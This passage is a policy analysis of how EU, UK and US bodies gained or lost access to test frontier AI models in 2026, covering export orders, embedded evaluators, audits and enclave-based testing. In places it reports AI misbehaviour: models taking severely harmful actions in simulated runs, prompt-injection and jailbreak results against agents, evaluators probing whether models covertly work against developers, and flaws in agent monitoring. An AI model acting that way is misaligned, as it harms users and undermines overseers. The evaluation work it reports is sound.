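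The June export order then complicated the talks. Even after Washington eased its restrictions, foreign institutions didn't know whether they would get access, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched on 1 September.

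Nothing public suggests that the Commission invoked Article 92 to get this access, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement". The new power may still have helped, because Virkkunen had already said that access would become mandatory where necessary from August. But ENISA got the model three months after Anthropic released it to selected customers, too late to influence that release. An anonymous EU official told the news agency AFP that the same problem could arise again.

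### Questions to the developers

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August, when it sent out two sets of formal questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. News reports that the EU had questioned over 30 companies after the summer's AI incidents therefore make the safety inquiry sound broader than it was.

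Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, since Mätzler's firm represents developers in their dealings with the AI Office. Mondaq may give the later date because Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend (Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*).

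The Commission did not name the companies, but Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, and the AI Office had judged these insufficient. On 6 November it sent the two companies more questions. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* lists them: how many incidents had occurred, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible, and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and could open investigations.

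These exchanges could lead to a compliance evaluation, which the AI Office can begin only if written answers are insufficient. That route is slow. More than three months after the first questions, the Office was not known to have tested anything under Article 92.

### When Washington forbids what Brussels demands

Suppose an American developer sells a model in Europe, and the Commission gives it 30 days to provide the AI Office with the same access that the developer's own employees have. A week later, the US Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign person uses the model, as it did with Anthropic in June. The AI Office is a foreign organisation, so the developer can't give it access without a licence. The EU's detailed rules make no exception for a ban imposed by a foreign government.

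| The developer's choice | Risk in the United States | Risk in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Give the AI Office access | Fines, loss of export rights, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations | None for refusing access |
| Refuse | None | A fine of up to 3% of turnover, and restrictions on the model |
| Apply for a licence and ask Brussels for more time | None while it waits | None if the Commission extends the deadline |
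| Offer tests by Americans in the United States | Low for bare scores, higher for technical details sent to Brussels | The Commission may insist on its own staff |
| Leave the EU market | None | Lost sales, and possibly a fine for having refused earlier |

The developer would almost certainly obey the US government, because its executives live in the United States and could go to prison there. A sensible first step would be to apply for the licence and ask the Commission for an extension, which the developer must request before the deadline passes. The Commission will consider whether a delay would harm its investigation.

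If Commerce refuses the licence, the developer could contest a fine under the AI Act by arguing that it had no lawful way to comply. The Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, and the fines must be proportionate. The Commission could answer that the company chose to sell in Europe. No court is known to have decided this question.

Using American testers offers the best chance of a compromise. The EU rules have no nationality requirement, so the Commission could appoint an American non-profit whose US-citizen staff would test the models in San Francisco and send the Commission the scores. This would follow the staffing model of Huawei's testing centre in Banbury. Commerce might still object that the Americans were working for a foreign authority, and the Commission would have to rely on results it could not fully check.

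Moving the model to a European data centre would not solve the problem, because US export law can also cover transfers inside a foreign country.

The Commission has limited means of enforcing its demand. It can collect a fine from the developer's assets in Europe, where national courts enforce its decisions, but American courts generally won't enforce foreign penalties. It can't send officials into a data centre in California against the company's wishes. Banning the model would achieve little if Europeans had already lost access to it, as they did in June. A ban is a stronger threat when the US government lets a developer sell to Europeans but denies European governments access to the model.

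An informal American request would be easier for the EU to overcome. If the White House asked a developer to make the AI Office wait, as it reportedly did with British testers in September, the developer would have no legal excuse for refusing a formal EU demand. It could tell the White House that refusing would expose it to a large fine. Giving developers this reason to decline informal requests may be the most useful thing about the EU's power, though Washington could then issue an order instead.

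### Foreign control or market access

American officials have long objected to this kind of regulation. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. The same month, President Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines on those companies. Article 92 strengthens this objection because it could give foreign officials access to the systems of companies whose models Washington treats as a matter of national security.

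The EU answers that it governs access to its own market. The Act also applies to European developers such as Mistral, and a company that doesn't want to comply can choose not to sell in the EU. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration inspects drug factories abroad and can block imports from those that refuse inspection.

That answer works well for tests of the product Europeans use. It is less convincing for weights and internal systems, because a developer uses the same weights for customers around the world, and a leak from Brussels could harm people outside the EU. The Commission could reduce this worry by testing models on the developer's own servers and asking for weights only when it could not answer its question any other way.

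Europe's dependence on American technology may matter more than the legal argument. The official who spoke to AFP said the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms. But the risk of a dispute with Washington doesn't always stop the Commission, which in July fined Google €890 million under a separate law on digital markets.

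## British testers shut out and readmitted, September to December 2026

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's legal power to evaluate models. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and the White House reportedly asked for a delay on other new models, the British government could only negotiate. By mid-October it said its testers were working on the latest models again.

### Mythos 5.1 goes to American organisations only

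On 1 September Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which, like their predecessors, were one model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 lets vetted researchers do sensitive work on hacking and biology that the generally available Fable 5.1 blocks (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Researchers apply through either a scheme for defensive security professionals or one for life scientists (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Anthropic said it had developed the life sciences scheme with the US government.

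In its announcement, Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations". It added that it was coordinating with the US government to bring in more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

UK AISI did not get the model. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. On 16 June, a minister had told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations to have had Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

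The institute lost more than early access. According to Ticong, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government testers model versions from several stages of development, early safeguards and internal security information, and had changed its defences because of what they found. British testers could presumably still use Fable 5.1 as ordinary customers, but only with its filters on. They couldn't check Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

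OpenAI, by contrast, let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it that week, on 3 September, although OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability as "critical".

About a week after Mythos 5.1 launched, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had refused the institute access to it. Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, summarises the report at length. British security officials feared this was the start of a pattern in which the institute would no longer see the most advanced models. Some suspected that Anthropic had acted at the US administration's request, but they had no confirmation.

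The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. De Zoete may have been replying to *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, in which Byrne (2026) complained on 7 September that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting.

De Zoete wrote that the institute still had pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models. Its "trusted relationships" let it test models "that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint. He was arguing, in effect, that the institute can follow what the technology can do without testing every model. That is reasonable for measuring capability, but less so for measuring how likely a model is to misbehave. In the institute's own July incident, Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often than OpenAI's model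 did, so a test of Astra can't replace a test of Mythos 5.1.

### The White House request and its reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter (CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Neither company would comment, and the White House did not reply to either outlet.

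The report embarrassed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had met President Trump in New York two days earlier. On that trip, Burnham proposed a leading role for UK AISI in AI regulation and safety.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could now give Britain early access without angering the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Trump's representatives and the companies did not immediately comment on this either.

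The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not say whether the institute had received Argon before Google announced it, and he did not name any model from Anthropic or OpenAI. The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

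| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic limits Mythos 5.1 to US organisations | Anthropic's announcement |
| By 3 September | UK AISI tests GPT-6 Astra before its release | Cabinet Office statement and de Zoete's letter |
| Not known | ONCD asks developers to make British testers wait | Two anonymous sources in Politico, then an anonymous British official |
| By 11 October | The administration drops the request | The Telegraph, with no public confirmation from Washington |
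| 12 October | UK AISI is testing the latest models | Narayan, on the record |

Many news reports described the request to wait as a ban. Business Standard wrote in its headline that Trump "tells" the companies to withhold models, but in its first sentence that his administration "requested" it. ITPro opened its story by saying that the institute "won't be granted access" to new models, although the request would have allowed access after an American review. Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing.

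The Straits Times made a subtler change by describing a request not to share models "before release". If American officials finished testing a model two weeks before its launch, the British would have two weeks to test it before launch under the request as Politico described it, but no time under a ban on any sharing before release.

### Whether the request came before the refusal of Mythos 5.1

No available account gives an exact date for the request. Butcher writes that it came in September and prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but he has probably merged two events. Anthropic restricted the model at its launch on 1 September, so the request would have had to arrive that day for his account to be right.

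Two statements suggest there was an earlier request. The American official told Politico that US review first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic said publicly that it was coordinating with the government on who would get Mythos 5.1 next.

That last point is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic had said almost the same thing about Mythos 5 two months earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June, said the company had restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations and was coordinating with the US government to add international partners. UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July, so such coordination didn't always keep British testers out.

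An earlier request is still possible, even though OpenAI gave Britain GPT-6 Astra to test at about the time Anthropic refused. The request was only to wait, so if American officials had already tested Astra, OpenAI could have shared it and still complied.

The US government probably influenced who received Mythos 5.1, but no public evidence shows that it asked Anthropic to exclude British testers before 1 September. Politico said only that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request so far.

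### Why Washington and Anthropic held back

The official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The first people to use a model that finds software flaws can fix or exploit those flaws before others can. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

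The request also fitted earlier policy. The executive order of 2 June had given the US government first access to new models. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities, according to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

But this better explains why the United States wanted to go first than why Britain had to wait. PHP has the same flaws in both countries, and a second skilled team would probably find more of them before launch. Anthropic had also given Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations while UK AISI went without. Delaying UK AISI's access improves security only if the institute is more likely than those organisations to leak or misuse a model, and no official is known to have argued that it is.

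Protecting America's national lead is a more plausible reason for Anthropic's refusal than protecting its own business. US officials had at first opposed giving Mythos to any foreign government, reportedly to protect that lead. British officials told the Financial Times they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, and Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. But commercial protection is a poor explanation, because UK AISI doesn't compete with Anthropic and tests models for free.

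The administration was at times openly hostile to foreign oversight. In the week of the Politico report, Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". But UK AISI can't regulate anyone, while the EU can fine American developers, and the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra that same month. The administration also dropped its request just as Narayan was preparing to say in a speech that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, which suggests that officials were not mainly trying to punish British ambitions to regulate.

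The most convincing explanation for Mythos 5.1 is that Anthropic was being careful. The June export order had taken Anthropic's two newest models off the market, and the Commerce Department had kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was dictating which companies could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

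Anthropic also had no published rule to follow. In August a group of senators asked the administration what standards it used to restrict models, including for foreign nationals (Office of Senator Gillibrand). In September organisations from the left and right were still asking the administration to release its AI security framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Without a published rule, a company has good reason to launch with American users and ask about foreign users later. OpenAI is not known to have received an export order, which may be why it took a different approach with Astra.

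But Anthropic had the same reasons for caution in July, when UK AISI was testing Mythos 5. Ticong asks what made Mythos 5.1 different, and nobody has answered publicly. UK AISI's July incident may have made it easier to refuse access, particularly as the institute's riskiest cyber tests were still on hold, but no known source makes that connection. Anthropic was still open to other outside scrutiny, and on 9 September it promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed the security incidents at OpenAI.

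### Whether the United States could do its own review

A request to wait for an American review is reasonable only if the Americans can do one promptly. CAISI was the obvious body to do it, but it had a difficult year.

In June, Sean Cairncross, who heads ONCD, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the new executive order. CAISI continued testing models internally, according to the Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. White House officials had also made CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company. Some officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

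The centre's director, a former Anthropic researcher, had lost his job in April, and some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason. In November the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, still had no permanent director. The head of its parent body was filling in, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politicians would alter or suppress findings, while others thought the connection might bring the centre more money and influence. The centre's budget was still about one-eighth of UK AISI's.

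None of this proves that the United States couldn't test a model. CAISI had relationships with the main developers going back to the Biden administration, and OpenAI called CAISI capable of sophisticated work. The more serious doubt is whether American testers could work fast enough. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three new models between them on 22 September alone. If American testers took the full 30 days that the executive order allows before a release, British testers would get the model on launch day.

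Outsiders also couldn't tell whether a review had finished or even started, because CAISI published nothing. UK AISI reported on its tests of GPT-6 Astra four days after the Politico story. The request made UK AISI wait behind CAISI, even though UK AISI had more money and published some of its findings.

### How Britain responded

The British government played down the problem in public, saying that the institute "continues to work closely with the US government" and that no country could tackle the risks alone. Narayan lobbied privately for access, according to the Telegraph report that Butcher summarises. That report also mentions restored access to Google DeepMind's models, although Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the request.

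Narayan credited "the conversations we've had" for the result. Any offers the British made in those conversations are not public. The lobbying may have worked, but the administration was also changing its mind about AI safety more generally. On 9 October its new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

Before Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what would happen if Britain lost access to the newest models, according to an August Financial Times report relayed by Minval. The assessment covered ordinary users, including British companies, but not government testers. The two groups could lose access separately. In September, British companies could use Fable 5.1 while UK AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1.

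On 24 October, four days before its budget, the government announced another £120 million for UK AISI. More staff and better tests should make the institute more useful to developers. But it was already the best-funded body of its kind when the White House asked developers to make it wait, so more money won't protect it from another request like that.

The government also announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, the lab will be an independent non-profit that uses AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments, so it is not an evaluator.

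The companies are contributing mostly in kind. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, plus "trusted access to its most capable relevant models". Anthropic promised up to £100 million in credits, along with access and technical support. Google DeepMind said only that it "will look to provide" access to its models.

The lab gives OpenAI and Anthropic another reason to argue in Washington for British access. Their promises are still subject to US export law, and the White House could ask them to make the lab wait too. The British government also has a conflict of interest, because it now relies on the two companies for up to two-thirds of the lab's backing, while UK AISI is supposed to report frankly on their models.

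### The December tests and the terms of access

On 1 December UK AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed the hardest hacking test it had built. The test, called Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that holds sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to the Swiss radio station RFJ. GPT-6.2 Astra finished it in a little over five hours without human help.

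The institute had expected the test to stay difficult for some time, but the models solved it on their first attempt. The institute said both models did original, experimental security research on their own, which it had not seen a model do before. The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. A set-up error also made the task easier than intended. UK AISI still treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

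Running the test without those safeguards required a configuration that ordinary customers don't get, so OpenAI was still giving the institute deep access. The published results don't show whether the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. They also contain no information about Anthropic, since the institute said only that it planned to test other companies' models. It is not publicly known whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

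Neither government is known to have published the request, the reversal or any conditions on the restored access. As reported, the reversal lets developers share models with Britain but doesn't oblige them to. It isn't clear whether an American review must still come first, how long one may take, or whether the change covers models restricted to selected users, as Mythos 5.1 was.

British ministers are unlikely to fill these gaps. When asked in January 2026 which developers had given UK AISI early access, Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). That protects the companies' launch plans, but it means the public may hear about the next refusal only through a leak or a developer's announcement. In October, Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to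 be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

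## Ways to arrange foreign evaluation so that it lasts

Britain's testers regained access in October 2026 without any published promise that they could keep it. A foreign-run evaluator can try to secure its access in at least six ways, which it can combine. In the table, "host order" means a government order like the one in June 2026 that barred foreign persons from two models.

| Arrangement | Who can end access | What crosses the border | What the team can test | What survives a host order |
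|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Developer or host state | Questions and answers | Behaviour and abilities, with safeguards off if the developer agrees | Results already collected |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer, or host state through visas and export law | People, and later their findings | Training, unreleased models, monitoring and staff practice | Work by host citizens employed by a host-country organisation |
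| Joint testing with the host's institute | Developer or either government | Test designs and scores | Whatever the host's institute can see | The host institute's share of the work |
| Vetted or host-country staff | Developer, or host state by refusing clearance | Findings | Depends on the access the developer gives | Work by host citizens, unless the order also bars foreign organisations |
| Published weights | Nobody, once the team has a copy | The weights | The bare model, including its internals | All work on that copy outside the host state |
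| Inspectors with treaty status | Host state, by leaving or breaking the treaty | Inspectors and agreed data | Whatever the treaty lists | The legal right, though perhaps not entry |

Remote access is the cheapest arrangement and the easiest to cut off. Hiring host-country citizens, as the Huawei centre in Banbury did, or letting the host vet foreign staff can protect access against a ban on foreign individuals, but not against a ban on foreign governments.

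Joint testing gives the foreign team a partner inside the host government. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user. The flaws looked harmless at first because other protections blocked them. The testers then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites. British users faced the same risk, but a British partner learns of such a flaw only if CAISI or the developer passes it on.

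CAISI can also offer a partner more than it could in 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give it early access to new models, according to MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review*. But a month later the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. A foreign team that works through its host country's institute depends on that institute's independence as well as its own.

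A treaty would bind the host government, which a contract with OpenAI can't do, but no international AI inspectorate with treaty status exists. Even a treaty would not guarantee access, since the UN inspectors in Iraq had a very strong mandate and still lost entry. A status agreement between Britain and the United States would be easier to negotiate than a global inspectorate. It could set the testers' purpose, length of stay, duties and immunities, and commit the US government to grant visas and an export licence in advance. A later president could withdraw from the agreement, but that would take longer and attract more attention than quietly asking a developer to end the testers' access.

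### What published weights allow

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so American testers can study them without the developers' consent. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from China's DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. It ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, so the company couldn't read the questions or cut off the test.

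CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528, which it considered the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI has since tested other Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking.

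The comparison may be slightly uneven. Testers can reach closed American models only through their developers' interfaces, where extra filters may stop some attacks, while downloaded weights come without those filters. The report also calls for care because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof that American AI "dominates" and said that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's approval, but it answered to a government that wanted American companies to win.

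Testers who rely on published weights can't check what filters DeepSeek puts around its own app, how it handles users' data, or how its staff use and monitor models internally. They also can't examine a model until the developer releases it, and by then others may have downloaded the weights, so their testing can't prevent a dangerous release. The developer can also keep its next model closed.

The developer's cooperation helps evaluators even when the weights are published. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, and METR reviewed the company's own danger tests for them and recommended changes. Outsiders could not have reviewed those tests from the weights alone. Published weights help UK AISI mainly with Chinese models and older or smaller American ones, since the most advanced American models are closed.

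### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge the same day, but the two companies then acted quite differently.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for it, and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Accenture therefore has more to lose from annoying Anthropic than a nonprofit with its own money does. A number of evaluators objected to arrangements of this kind in an open letter, arguing that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

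METR got the deepest access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six of its employees received office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture (the design of the network). According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic generally tries to share such details after an internal review if the stakes justify it. METR keeps the team's work separate even from its other researchers who collaborate with Anthropic.

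Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, so Anthropic seems to have conceded some control during the talks. METR was in a strong position to bargain. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, had acknowledged that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments of advanced models.

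Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. SecureBio, an American biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will get more information than those in the lowest and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

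### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator | Developer | Task | Length | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Not reported | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
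| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological risk chapter | Not reported | Anthropic must approve |
| Accenture and Faculty | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial tests | Not reported | Not reported |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Four months | Redactions, and a special rule for staff conversations |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not reported | Not reported |
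| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | No public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Model internals during training | Not reported | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo has a team of six and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, even if that information supports Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells the team only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

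These terms are better in one respect than those of an earlier pilot at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and their company-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI got a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose any redactions.

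Critics said the November agreements fell well short of an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). That rule will probably deter employees who want to report a problem privately. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, reportedly over sharing information with outside collaborators, made similar criticisms. Their dismissals give them a grievance against the company, but may also make current staff more cautious.

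OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The agreements cover material that no public interface would show, such as training data and intermediate versions of models. But none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

### Nationality and dismissal

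The reported terms at both companies contain no nationality rule. Accenture's parent company is Irish, Faculty is based in London, and Apollo also has staff there. So at least two of the chosen evaluators have strong foreign links, even though Anthropic was restricting Mythos 5.1 to American organisations the same autumn. It is unclear whether Faculty's London staff could work on a model restricted in this way.

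OpenAI could also exclude foreigners without a written rule. In many cases it approves each member of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Nobody has reported OpenAI rejecting anyone for their nationality, but an evaluator might not learn the reason for a rejection.

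Neither company is known to have published a rule on who may dismiss an evaluator during an assessment, for what reason or with how much notice. In practice the developer can dismiss one, since it controls the building, the computers and the accounts. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it accepts that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

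### The White House accord and the Illinois law

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord commits each company to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the auditor's reports.

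The auditor's task is narrower than many news reports implied. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord, which calls for assessments of "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could answer yes even if the company had designed weak controls. On 3 December the White House described the job more broadly, as monitoring model safety. The companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to aim for a first board committee review by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

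The accord has no rules on an auditor's nationality, qualifications, pay or dismissal, and doesn't require anyone to publish audit results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. The signatories must work out standards among themselves. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an auditing company asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both views come from companies that sell audits and would gain from such rules, but the accord does leave the gap they describe.

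OpenAI said its four November agreements support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This suggests that an AI evaluator such as Apollo could fill the auditor's role, or part of it, without being an accounting or cybersecurity firm. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) adds that a company which publicly commits to such controls and then ignores them could face claims for deceptive practices or, if it is listed, for misleading investors. That gives companies a reason to keep an auditor, though any independent auditor would do.

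Illinois has gone further by putting outside audits of advanced AI developers into state law. A legal duty is harder to drop than a voluntary pledge, but it protects the audit more than any particular auditor. If the federal government barred foreigners from a model, the developer could replace a British auditor with an American one. A state also can't issue visas or exempt anyone from federal export law, so a foreign team hired for an Illinois audit would still need every federal permission described earlier.

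### Testing without revealing the weights or the questions

Developers want to protect their weights, and government testers want to protect their questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argued in 2025 that effective outside evaluation needs "mutual privacy", in which neither side has to show the other its secrets. The most practical proposal uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A test would run like this:

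1. The two sides agree on a program that will ask the questions and score the answers.
2. The enclave starts the program, and the chip signs a statement identifying exactly which code is running. Engineers call this attestation.
3. Each side checks the statement. The developer then sends its encrypted weights and the tester sends its encrypted questions, with keys that only the enclave can use.
4. The program runs the test and releases only what both sides agreed on, such as a score.
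5. The enclave deletes everything else.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a working enclave prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had already published. The method also lets outsiders check that a published score came from a particular model and test. UK AISI and Anthropic have tried an enclave in a trial that the nonprofit OpenMined ran, but with stand-ins for the secret model and questions. Nobody is known to have tested a leading unreleased model this way.

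An enclave's protection can also fail. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a cheap device attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. An attacker can use those keys to forge the attestation. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has if it hosts the test in its own data centre. Hosting the test in a neutral data centre, or one that both sides guard, would reduce the risk.

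Cryptography offers stronger guarantees but requires much more computation. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported proofs for models of up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes each. That is far too slow for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, and the developer can still read the tester's question. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, can hide the question but is even slower for large models.

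Enclaves could ease one of the export problems, because a British tester who sees only a score doesn't receive any controlled technical details that the model might have written. But she also can't check the transcript for mistakes that don't show in the score. An order that treats any use of a model as an export would probably still stop her from testing it.

Confidential testing also doesn't help answer questions about the company's conduct. Brundage and colleagues grade audits from AAL-1 to AAL-4 by how much confidence they justify. The highest level is meant to hold up even if a company tries to deceive its auditors, and international inspectors would probably need something close to it. For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend only AAL-1 and AAL-2. Foreign evaluators should therefore use enclaves in addition to ordinary contracts and security, at least for the next few years.

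### What a contract should settle

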